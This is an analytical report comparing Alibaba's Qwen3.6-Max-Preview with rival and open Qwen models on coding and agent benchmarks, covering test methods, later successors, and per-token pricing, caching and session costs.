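Max-Preview did not lead on SWE-bench Pro or Terminal-Bench 2.0. It was behind Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 on both. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it was also behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and level with Opus 4.6.

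With 731 tasks, a score of 57% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so small differences in this table mean little. If Alibaba's chart used the same Opus 4.5 score as the later model card, Max-Preview led Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro by 0.2 points, or one or two tasks. That lead is inconclusive, as is GPT-5.4's 0.4-point lead over Max-Preview. Opus 4.7's seven-point lead is too large to be explained by chance, although differences between the two companies' test methods may account for part of it.

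Anthropic's SWE-bench Pro score for Opus 4.6 is almost four points below the score Alibaba reported for the older Opus 4.5. The two companies' methods probably differ enough that their scores are not directly comparable, since it would be surprising if the newer model were worse at this work.

The testing methods are more alike on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic and Google both used the Terminus 2 scaffold, as did Alibaba for its open models. Max-Preview scored four points below Opus 4.7 and three below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which amounts to three or four of the benchmark's 89 tasks. OpenAI used its own scaffold for GPT-5.4, which may explain some of GPT-5.4's lead of almost ten points over Max-Preview. However, an independent test of GPT-5.4 with a third scaffold produced a similar score, 74.7%.

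GLM-5.1, the other rival in the chart, is harder to compare with Max-Preview. Build Fast with AI's review lists GLM-5.1 at 63.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 56.6% on SWE-bench Pro, which would put it just behind Max-Preview on both. But the review also lists Max-Preview at 58.4% on SWE-bench Pro instead of 57.3%, so its figures for that test may contain a mistake.

### How Alibaba ran the tests

The text of the Max-Preview announcement does not describe the test settings. Alibaba published nearly identical notes on its test settings for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B four days earlier and for Qwen3.6-27B two days later. It therefore probably tested Max-Preview the same way, but it has not confirmed this.

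For SWE-bench Pro, Alibaba Cloud used an internal scaffold with a command line and file-editing tools. It also corrected "some problematic tasks" in the public set and tested all the models in its table on the corrected version. This is reasonable, since a correct patch can fail a broken task. But Alibaba's notes do not identify the tasks or describe the changes, so nobody else can reproduce the scores exactly. Comparisons within Alibaba's table may still be fair, but comparisons with scores from Anthropic or OpenAI are less so.

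Other developers alter the test too. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a scientific AI model, changed the official SWE-bench Pro environment because agents could find the answers in the project's git log. The log records changes to the codebase and can include the fix that the model is supposed to write. The paper also used a different scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Scores labelled "SWE-bench Pro" can therefore come from several versions of the test.

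Alibaba tested the open models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using a machine with 32 processor cores and 48 GB of memory, and averaged five runs. It allowed up to three hours per task, a long limit that favours models that generate long reasoning.

Alibaba ran 78 SkillsBench tasks, leaving out those that depend on external online services. It used the OpenCode scaffold, which Li and colleagues did not use in their main comparison. They found that the choice of scaffold can change the result considerably. With Skills, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61.2% of the tasks in Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands. That eight-point difference is close to Max-Preview's 10.3-point lead over Claude on this test, as reported by Build Fast with AI. If Alibaba ran Claude in a scaffold that did not suit it, the real lead could be much smaller.

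The two in-house tests deserve the most caution. A company that builds a benchmark chooses the tasks and the grading method, and it can run the test repeatedly while developing a model. The model may end up especially good at that test even if nobody intended this. In its notes of 16 April, Alibaba described QwenClawBench as internal and promised to release it soon, so outsiders had little or no chance to try it before the Max-Preview announcement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was already available then, has the top score of 60.5 among the 12 models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Alibaba may have changed the tasks since April, so this score does not settle which model led at the time.

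Max-Preview's most striking lead was on QwenWebBench. Build Fast with AI gives its rating as 1,558, compared with 1,182 for Opus 4.5. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1,182 − 1,558) ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.90

The AI judge would therefore prefer Max-Preview's work about nine times out of ten. But the rating of 1,182 would put Opus 4.5 more than 200 points below Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba rated at 1,397. A model with 3 billion active parameters is unlikely to build far better web pages than what was recently Anthropic's best model. The judge may favour the style of Alibaba's models, or Alibaba may have calculated the ratings from different sets of matches, in which case they cannot be compared.

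Reports also differ on how much Max-Preview improves on Qwen3.6-Plus in SciCode. Alibaba Cloud's announcement gives a gain of 6.3 points, while Build Fast with AI and Claw Times, which cites BigGo Finance, give 10.8. Both outlets' figures for the other tests match Alibaba's, so they may have used an earlier version of the announcement that Alibaba later corrected. Independent testing by Artificial Analysis supports the lower figure, with scores of 46.9% for Max-Preview and 40.7% for Plus, a gain of 6.2 points.

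### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis combines its results into a single score for each model, the Intelligence Index. Max-Preview scored 51.8 on version 4.0, which was in use when Alibaba released the model. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes this version as an average of ten benchmarks. The firm gives every model the same prompts and tools (a command line and web access), so differences between scaffolds affect its scores less than they affect the developers' own figures.

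Version 4.0 of the index replaced three tests on which the best models already had near-perfect scores, covering general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition programming. In one of the new tests, models produce documents and spreadsheets. Another consists of factual questions, with points deducted for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, and the third contains 71 unpublished physics problems. Only two of the ten tests, SciCode and Terminal-Bench Hard, are mainly about programming, so the index measures general ability more than coding.

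When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, GPT-5.2 led with 51 and Claude Opus 4.5 was second with 49. Max-Preview's 51.8 was slightly above both. By April, Max-Preview had caught up with the best models of a few months earlier, which fits the comparison Alibaba chose to make.

Max-Preview scored only slightly higher than Qwen3.6-Plus, which scored 50. Design for Online's *Qwen* entry for Max-Preview lists the firm's results on seven of the ten tests, and Design for Online also lists Plus's results on those seven.

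| Test by Artificial Analysis | What it covers | Qwen3.6-Plus (%) | Max-Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 40.7 | 46.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Difficult command-line tasks | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 25.7 | 28.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 75.2 | 76.6 |
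| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Technical support with tools | 97.7 | 95.9 |

The clearest improvement is on SciCode, as Alibaba reported. On command-line tasks, Artificial Analysis found no difference, whereas Alibaba reported that Max-Preview gained 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The two tests use different tasks, so both results could be correct, but the gain may not carry over to command-line work in general.

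Scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared. Max-Preview earlier scored 51.8, but *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3.6 Max Preview*, the Spanish edition of Artificial Analysis' page on the model, now gives an estimated score of 28. The score fell because Artificial Analysis replaced some tests with harder ones, and 28 is still well above the median of 12 for comparable models on the new scale. Comparing the old 51.8 with a newer model's score from a later version will therefore understate the progress since April.

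Vals AI, another testing firm, ran Max-Preview on SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier relative of SWE-bench Pro. It has 500 tasks that human experts checked for OpenAI in 2024. Deng and colleagues note that 161 of these tasks need changes to only one or two lines. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives Max-Preview 72.8%. This result doesn't directly test the 57.3% that Alibaba reported on SWE-bench Pro, but it allows a fairer comparison between models because Vals AI gave nearly all of them the same minimal scaffold, with a command line as the only tool.

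| Model, with the same scaffold | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 73.4 |
| **Qwen3.6-Max-Preview** | **72.8** |

Here Max-Preview scored below even Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.1, the two rivals in Alibaba's chart. The 3.6-point gap equals 18 tasks and could partly be chance. Max-Preview also solved three fewer tasks than Plus, the cheaper model it was supposed to improve on, though that difference is too small to matter.

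Most of the tasks would take a person less than an hour. Of the 42 that would take one to four hours, Max-Preview solved 13, Opus 4.5 solved 17 and GLM-5.1 solved 19. The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that Max-Preview is particularly strong on longer tasks, the kind SWE-bench Pro emphasizes.

The Vals AI test may put Alibaba's closed models at a disadvantage. Its scaffold lacks the file-editing tool that Alibaba's scaffold had, and Vals AI acknowledges that a better scaffold may exist for any given model. Qwen3.7-Max, the successor to Max-Preview, scored even lower, at 68.8%, despite doing better on the Intelligence Index. Some of Max-Preview's shortfall may therefore come from working poorly with this scaffold rather than from weaker programming ability. The result is still relevant to developers who plan to use a simple scaffold.

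Vals AI also has its own composite, the Vals Index. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.6 Max Preview* gives the model 59.7% on the index, with a margin of two points, and appears to rank it 19th of 48.

### In what sense the claim was true

Alibaba could reasonably say that Max-Preview beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Alibaba's own runs of these tests. The lead was substantial on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and negligible on SWE-bench Pro. The claim to lead was false for both of those tests if it covered all the models available on 20 April. For SkillsBench and SciCode, Alibaba's comparison supports a lead over the selected rivals only. The results on QwenClawBench and QwenWebBench are the weakest evidence, because Alibaba designed and ran the tests itself.

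The leading scores have risen a lot since then. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because its scores no longer distinguish the best ones. Max-Preview was 54th out of 88 entries on the final list.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Skills has the highest SkillsBench score in Li and colleagues' latest results, at 67.3%. They used all 87 tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable with Alibaba's.

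Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max has also overtaken the April model. It scored 85.6% on SWE-bench Verified, almost 13 points more than Max-Preview. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that at launch the new model scored 58 on a later version of the Intelligence Index, 11 points more than Qwen3.7-Max, and ranked fifth overall.

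## How far ahead of the open models is Max-Preview?

In Alibaba's own tests, Max-Preview beat Qwen3.6-27B by about 4 to 8 percentage points and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by about 6 to 27. Independent tests ranked the models in the same order. The lead was smallest in repairing existing code. It lasted less than four months, because in August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, an open model no larger than Qwen3.6-27B that almost certainly outperforms Max-Preview.

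### Alibaba's scores for the four models

Alibaba's scores for the family are spread over several announcements. The open models' scores come from the 27B's model card, and Hugging Face hosts a copy of it. Alibaba published Max-Preview's scores in a chart. Most of them are read aloud, along with Plus's scores, in *Qwen 3.6 Max (FULLY FREE)*, a video from the day of release.

The video gives no scores for NL2Repo, a test in which a model builds a whole software project from a written description. A post on DEV Community, a website for programmers, lists Plus at 37.9. Alibaba Cloud reported that Max-Preview scored 5.0 points higher, which makes 42.9. That fits the statement in the video that Claude Opus 4.5 was still ahead on this test, since the model card lists Opus 4.5 at 43.2.

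| Test | Max-Preview | Plus | 27B | 35B-A3B | Max-Preview's lead over 27B | Max-Preview's lead over 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (%) | 57.3 | 56.6 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | 65.4 | 61.6 | 59.3 | 51.5 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| SkillsBench (%) | 55.6 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 7.4 | 26.9 |
| NL2Repo (%) | 42.9 | 37.9 | 36.2 | 29.4 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| QwenClawBench | 59.0 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
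| SuperGPQA (%) | 73.9 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| QwenWebBench (Elo) | 1,532 | 1,495 | 1,487 | 1,397 | 45 | 135 |

SuperGPQA consists of graduate-level questions from many subjects and is the only test here that does not involve programming or agents. Alibaba Cloud describes the same scaffolds and settings for Plus as for the open models, so the scores should be reasonably comparable within the family.

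Max-Preview leads both open models on all seven tests, so its first place is fairly secure, but some of the individual gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. On SWE-bench Pro, it leads the 27B by 3.8 points, or about 28 of the 731 tasks. The difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about five points, or somewhat less when both models attempt the same tasks, so chance could explain much of that lead. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 7.8-point lead over the 35B-A3B.

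The largest gap is on SkillsBench, where Max-Preview solved almost twice as many tasks as the 35B-A3B. The 27B did much better than the 35B-A3B on this test and beat Plus, a closed model. It may also be slightly more dependable than Plus on Claw-Eval, another test of agents. The model card includes a stricter Claw-Eval score that counts only tasks a model completes in all three attempts, and the 27B scored 60.6 on it. ToolHalla, a website that reviews AI tools, gives Plus 58.7. This seems to be the stricter score too, because ToolHalla's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, 59.6, matches the stricter score on the model card.

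Max-Preview leads the 27B by 45 Elo points on QwenWebBench, which means the AI judge would prefer Max-Preview's web page about 56% of the time. Against the 35B-A3B, the figure is about 69%.

The model card also casts doubt on Max-Preview's apparently huge lead over Claude on this test. Build Fast with AI gave Claude Opus 4.5 a rating of 1,182, but the card lists it at 1,536, about the same as Max-Preview. The lower number may be another model's rating, since the card lists Alibaba's older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 1,186.

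### What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis tested all four models in spring 2026. Design for Online reproduces its preliminary scores for the 27B and the 35B-A3B. It does not name the version of the Intelligence Index, but the tests it lists were all in version 4.0, on which Max-Preview scored 51.8. Three of those tests were no longer in version 4.1.1.

| Artificial Analysis, spring 2026 | Max-Preview | Plus | 27B | 35B-A3B |
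|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence Index 4.0** | **51.8** | **50** | **45.8** | **43.5** |
| SciCode (%) | 46.9 | 40.7 | 39.8 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (%) | 43.9 | 43.9 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 28.9 | 25.7 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 88.8 | 88.2 | 84.2 | 84.1 |
| IFBench (%) | 76.6 | 75.2 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| AA-LCR (%) | 69.7 | 69.7 | 68.7 | 63.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (%) | 95.9 | 97.7 | 94.2 | 95.3 |

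The ranking is the same as Alibaba's, with Max-Preview six points above the 27B and about eight above the 35B-A3B. The Plus model also has most of that advantage.

Max-Preview's lead is larger in coding than overall. Design for Online also lists the firm's coding scores, 36.5 for the 27B and 35.1 for the 35B-A3B. Both match an average that weights Terminal-Bench Hard twice as heavily as SciCode. The same formula gives Max-Preview about 44.9, roughly eight points more than the 27B and ten more than the 35B-A3B. On the firm's score for agentic work, the 35B-A3B is slightly ahead of the 27B, at 65.1 to 64.5.

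These results are less favorable to the 27B than Alibaba's comparison with Claude Opus 4.5. In the model card, the 27B ties Opus at 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and beats it by 2.9 points on SkillsBench. On the Intelligence Index, the 27B scored about three points below the 49 that Opus had scored when version 4.0 of the index came out.

The SWE-bench Verified scores for the 27B and Max-Preview aren't directly comparable, because Vals AI tested Max-Preview with a simpler scaffold than Alibaba used for the 27B. Alibaba reported 77.2% for the 27B, and Vals AI measured 72.8% for Max-Preview. Plus scored 73.4% in Vals AI's test, but ToolHalla lists it at 78.8%. That 5.4-point difference for the same model is larger than the 27B's apparent 4.4-point lead over Max-Preview.

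The scaffold may matter even more for the smaller open model, the 35B-A3B. Alibaba reported a score of 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but Red Hat AI measured 54.8% with the same 16-bit weights. Developers whose tools differ from Alibaba's may find this model much further behind Max-Preview than they would expect from the model card.

### Is the advantage in knowledge, long tasks or repairing code?

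Gaps in percentage points are awkward to compare across tests because the tests differ in difficulty. Another measure is the share of an open model's shortfall from a perfect score that Max-Preview makes up. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, the 27B fell 46.5 points short. Max-Preview scored 3.8 points higher, making up 8% of that shortfall.

| Test | Kind of work | Share of the 27B's shortfall | Share of the 35B-A3B's shortfall |
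|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing and extending code | 8% | 15% |
| NL2Repo | Building a whole project | 11% | 19% |
| QwenClawBench | Everyday requests to an agent | 12% | 14% |
| SkillsBench | Specialist tasks with instructions | 14% | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 15% | 29% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 23% | 26% |

Max-Preview's lead over the 27B is smallest in code repair, larger in multi-step agent tasks, and largest in knowledge. Its lead over the 35B-A3B is largest on two of the multi-step agent tests, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

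The comparison between the two closed models supports part of this pattern. According to the video, Max-Preview improved on Plus by only 0.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, which tests code repair. It gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalizes wrong answers, and 8 on GDPval-AA, which tests professional work such as preparing documents.

Alibaba's tests of Plus and the 35B-A3B support the same conclusion. Plus leads by 5.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by much more on DeepPlanning, which tests long-range planning. DEV Community reports a DeepPlanning score of 41.5 for Plus, and Alibaba Cloud's announcement reports 25.9 for the 35B-A3B. Plus also leads by 48.2 to 37.0 on MCPMark, in which a model operates external software such as a web browser.

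The evidence about knowledge is less consistent. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Max-Preview made up 29% of the 27B's shortfall on GPQA Diamond but only 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, although both contain expert questions. Both also require reasoning, so neither measures knowledge alone.

The 27B was only one point behind Max-Preview on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, but nine points behind on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests long tasks where the model has to act, observe the result and choose its next step. A team that wants to ask questions about a long contract therefore has less reason to pay for Max-Preview than one that wants an agent to configure a server unsupervised.

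### How the 27B beat a much larger model at coding

Alibaba's best open model before Qwen3.6 was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an MoE model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Alibaba Cloud said that the 27B, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters, surpassed it on "every major coding benchmark". The model card supports this, as the 27B scores higher on all ten measures in the section on coding agents.

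The card also includes Qwen3.5-27B, the previous model of the same size, which helps to explain how this happened.

| Test | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 75.0 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (%) | 51.2 | 53.5 | 50.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | 41.6 | 59.3 | 52.5 |
| SkillsBench (%) | 27.2 | 48.2 | 30.0 |
| NL2Repo (%) | 27.3 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
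| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge (%) | 86.1 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| SuperGPQA (%) | 65.6 | 66.0 | 70.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 24.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| SimpleVQA, facts about images (%) | 56.0 | 56.1 | 67.1 |

The 27B gained 17.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 21 on SkillsBench between the two generations, while its knowledge scores barely changed. Since the number of parameters stayed the same, the gains probably come from training aimed at agentic coding. A model can learn to read an error message before trying again, or to follow a Skill's instructions, without storing many more facts.

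The 397B model also had less of an advantage at coding than its size suggests. It uses fewer parameters per token than the 27B, and the earlier 27B had already beaten it by 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. The new 27B leads it by one point on SWE-bench Verified, but that is a difference of five tasks out of 500, too few to show that the new model repairs code better. Its leads on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SkillsBench are more convincing.

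Outside agentic coding, the larger model usually scores higher. The card lists 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the 397B model leads on ten. The 27B leads by less than a point on the other two, AIME (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (a set of short programming problems). The gap is widest on SimpleVQA, at 11 points. A model can name an obscure building in a photograph only if it has learned the name, and a model with more parameters can store more such facts.

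The 35B-A3B, however, has more parameters than the 27B but scores slightly lower on SuperGPQA, so knowledge doesn't depend on total size alone. Max-Preview's size therefore can't be inferred from its strong score on that test.

At 16 bits per weight, the 397B model takes up about 794 GB and the 27B about 54 GB. The 27B fits on one data-center card and could give a developer similar or better results on coding tasks, provided the work did not depend heavily on obscure knowledge.

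### How long the lead lasted

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, 116 days after Max-Preview. Three days later, Willison (2026) pointed out that the model's score of 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index equalled that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The score was one point below those of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion.

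The 52 isn't directly comparable to Max-Preview's 51.8 because the two scores come from different versions of the index. The table shows how much the scale has changed. A dash means no score is available.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 51.8 | – | 28 (estimate) | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.8 | 38 | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43.5 | – | 18 | – |
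| Qwen3.7-Max | – | 47 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 52 | – | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | – | 58 | 40 | – |

Qubrid, a company that hosts AI models, confirms that the score of 52 belongs to version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced that version on 6 August and replaced it with version 4.2 on 4 September. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives the older 27B a score of 38 on version 4.1.1. Alibaba therefore raised the score of its 27-billion-parameter model by 14 points in less than four months.

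*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports both the 52 and the score of 47 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max. It describes an index of nine tests, which matches version 4.1.1. There is a small doubt about the version, because the article compares Qwen3.7-Max with Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba introduced on 2 August, and both models' scores could come from the version in use just before the update. Artificial Analysis called the update minor and said that it raised scores slightly without changing the rankings much, so Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Qwen3.7-Max is probably real, even if it is a little smaller than five points.

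Artificial Analysis has not published a score for Max-Preview on version 4.1.1. Max-Preview was ahead of Qwen3.6-27B on version 4.0 and behind its successor, Qwen3.7-Max. If that order held, Max-Preview would have scored between 38 and 47 on version 4.1.1, at least five points below Qwen3.8-27B.

Version 4.3 allows a more direct comparison with Alibaba's largest open model, the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, which scores 40. Artificial Analysis gives Max-Preview an estimated 28 without saying which version of the index it used. It was probably also 4.3, because the Max-Preview page lists the same tests as Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Reasoning)*. That page gives the smaller model 18, close to the 18.2 that Doubleword, another hosting company, lists for it on version 4.3.

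If the versions match, Max-Preview was 12 points behind Alibaba's best open model and ten ahead of the 35B-A3B. The 35B-A3B had also fallen further behind in relative terms, from 84% of Max-Preview's score on version 4.0 to about 65% on the later version. Version 4.2 added longer tasks, including professional work by agents and questions about thousands of pages of documents, and dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the two models were close. The wider gap fits the evidence that long tasks are the smaller model's main weakness, although Max-Preview's score is only an estimate.

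By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* listed a score of 20 for the new 27B on version 5.0.2 of the index. That score is not comparable with Max-Preview's 28. Artificial Analysis no longer lists an index score for Max-Preview.

Qwen3.8-27B also needs a lot of thinking to reach its best results. Qubrid reports that its score on version 4.1.1 falls from 52 at the highest effort setting to 44 at medium effort and 35 without thinking. At medium effort it would be behind Qwen3.7-Max, and it might or might not beat Max-Preview. At the highest setting, it took an average of 28.8 minutes per task on version 5.0.2, compared with a median of 15.6 for similar models. Someone who needs quick answers may therefore see a smaller improvement than they would expect from the headline score.

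## What does each model cost to use?

In Alibaba's Beijing region, Max-Preview cost 4.5 times as much per token as Qwen3.6-Plus and 7.5 times as much as Qwen3.6-Flash, the hosted version of the 35B-A3B. The open models are free to download, but they need a machine to run on, and a rented machine costs the same per hour whether busy or idle. Other companies also host the open models, often for less than Alibaba charges.

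### Alibaba's prices

Alibaba charges more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which the customer sends. Output includes the model's reasoning in thinking mode. The table gives list prices per million tokens, input first. Most are the September 2026 prices in Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*. The prices for Flash in Singapore and for the two open models that Alibaba hosts under their own names come from the late-November edition. Alibaba did not change its prices for Plus or for Flash in Beijing between September and late November.

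| Model | Input tokens per request | Beijing (CNY) | Singapore (CNY) | Singapore (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Preview | up to 128K | 9 / 54 | 9.74 / 58.46 | 1.30 / 7.80 |
| Max-Preview | 128K to 256K | 15 / 90 | 14.99 / 89.93 | 2.00 / 12.00 |
| Plus | up to 256K | 2 / 12 | 3.75 / 22.48 | 0.50 / 3.00 |
| Plus | 256K to 1M | 8 / 48 | 14.99 / 44.97 | 2.00 / 6.00 |
| Flash | up to 256K | 1.2 / 7.2 | 1.87 / 11.24 | 0.25 / 1.50 |
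| Flash | 256K to 1M | 4.8 / 28.8 | 7.49 / 29.98 | 1.00 / 4.00 |
| 35B-A3B | up to 256K | 1.8 / 10.8 | 2.81 / 16.86 | 0.375 / 2.25 |
| 27B | up to 256K | 3 / 18 | 4.50 / 26.98 | 0.60 / 3.60 |

Alibaba lists every price in yuan. The dollar column converts the Singapore prices at about 7.49 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by dollar prices published elsewhere. LLM Gateway, a reseller, listed Max-Preview at $1.30 and $7.80 in April, and Artificial Analysis lists Plus at $0.50 and $3.00.

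Max-Preview's premium over Plus was much smaller outside China. Alibaba charged 8% more for Max-Preview in Singapore than in Beijing, but 87% more for Plus, so Max-Preview cost only 2.6 times as much as Plus in Singapore.

Max-Preview's prices no longer apply. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, gave 9 October 2026 as the model's end date, and Alibaba had removed it from its list by late November. The prices still show what customers paid for the strongest Qwen3.6 model compared with Plus and Flash.

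On Alibaba's own service, the open models cost more than comparable closed ones. The 35B-A3B costs 50% more than Flash, which is the same model with a longer context window. The 27B costs 50% more than Plus, a closed model that scored higher on the Intelligence Index. Alibaba does not explain these prices. The 27B is dense, so each token takes a lot of computation, and the open models may also have fewer customers sharing their servers.

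### Why a slightly longer request can cost much more

Alibaba sets the price per token by the number of input tokens in a request, and applies that price to all of the request's tokens, not just those above the threshold. In the price list, 128K means exactly 128,000. A Max-Preview request with 127,000 input tokens cost CNY 1.14 for input, while one with 129,000 cost CNY 1.94. The extra 2,000 tokens raised the input cost by 69%, and the output price also rose by two thirds. The increase is larger for Plus, whose input price quadruples at 256,000 tokens.

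An agent's context grows as it works, so a long session can cross one of these limits without the user noticing. Many coding tools can summarize the conversation and continue from the summary. Doing this before the session reaches a limit saves money, though the model may lose details it needs later.

For models that support batch processing, Alibaba halves both the input and the output price if customers can wait for the results. Batch processing suits thousands of independent jobs, such as sorting support tickets, but not an agent, which has to see the result of one step before it can choose the next. Customers cannot combine the batch discount with the discount for cached input.

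### What a coding session costs

Suppose an agent spends a session fixing a bug. It sends 2 million input tokens in requests of under 128K each and writes 50,000 output tokens. In Beijing, the cost is:

- **Max-Preview:** 2 × 9 + 0.05 × 54 = CNY 20.70
- **Plus:** 2 × 2 + 0.05 × 12 = CNY 4.60
- **Flash:** 2 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 7.2 = CNY 2.76

Input makes up 87% of the bill in each case, although each output token costs six times as much as an input token. The input total is large because the model keeps nothing between requests. After each command, the agent must resend the whole conversation, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier commands.

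The session could consist of 40 requests that grow evenly from 10,000 input tokens to 90,000. The average request would then have 50,000 tokens, which gives the total of 2 million. The last request contains everything in the earlier ones, so only 90,000 of those tokens are new when the agent sends them, and the other 1.91 million, or about 96%, are repeats.

Cost therefore grows faster than the number of steps. At the same rate of growth, an 80-request session would use about 7.3 million input tokens, 3.6 times as many as the 40-request session. Its last requests would also contain more than 128,000 tokens each, which would put them in Max-Preview's more expensive tier.

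### How caching changes the bill

A context cache lets Alibaba reuse the work it has done on the repeated part of a request. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache*, customers using the explicit cache typically pay 125% of the normal input price to store text and 10% each time they reuse it. As a conversation grows, they pay the higher rate only for the new part. WaveSpeedAI, another reseller, listed the same proportions for Max-Preview, at $1.63 to store a million tokens and $0.13 to reuse them.

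Alibaba Cloud points out that reusing a cached passage once recovers the extra cost of storing it. Storing a passage and reusing it once costs 135% of the normal price of sending it once, compared with 200% for sending it twice without the cache.

If the cache works perfectly, the session's 2 million input tokens cost as much as about 303,500 tokens at the normal price:

90,000 × 1.25 + 1,910,000 × 0.10 = 303,500

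| Cost of the session | Beijing, no cache (CNY) | Beijing, cached (CNY) | Singapore, no cache (US$) | Singapore, cached (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Preview | 20.70 | 5.43 | 2.99 | 0.78 |
| Plus | 4.60 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| Flash | 2.76 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 35B-A3B, hosted by Alibaba | 4.14 | – | 0.86 | – |
| 27B, hosted by Alibaba | 6.90 | – | 1.38 | – |

Caching reduces the cost by about 74%. With caching, a session on Max-Preview costs a little more than an uncached session on Plus. The two open models have no cached price because Alibaba Cloud does not offer caching for them under their own names.

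Real savings will often be smaller because the cache expires five minutes after its last use. If the agent runs a test suite that takes ten minutes, the next request has to store the whole conversation again. For a 90,000-token conversation on Max-Preview, storing it again raised the input cost of one request from about CNY 0.08 to CNY 1.01.

The start of the request also has to match the stored text exactly, so listing an agent's tools in a different order prevents a match. The preserve_thinking option can help by leaving the earlier text intact, and Alibaba Cloud says it can make better use of cached work.

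Alibaba also has an implicit cache that works automatically and charges 20% of the usual price for reused text, but its November list of supported models does not include Qwen3.6 Plus or Flash. Users of these models have to mark the text they want to cache, or use a coding tool that does it for them. Anyone who assumes that caching is automatic could pay almost four times as much as necessary.

### Long answers and failed attempts

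Output length matters much more once most of the input is cached. In the cached session, output accounts for half of the bill. If Flash wrote 200,000 tokens instead of 50,000, the session would cost at least CNY 1.80 in Beijing, more than Plus would cost at its original output length. The agent would also have to resend the extra text in later requests, which would add to the input.

Most of the output may be reasoning that the user never reads. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the 27B took about 100 seconds to begin its visible answer and generated about 57 tokens a second. That suggests about 5,700 tokens of reasoning, which would cost about two cents at Alibaba's Singapore price. With a 500-token answer, reasoning would make up more than 90% of the output charge. Turning thinking off for simple questions is an easy way to save money.

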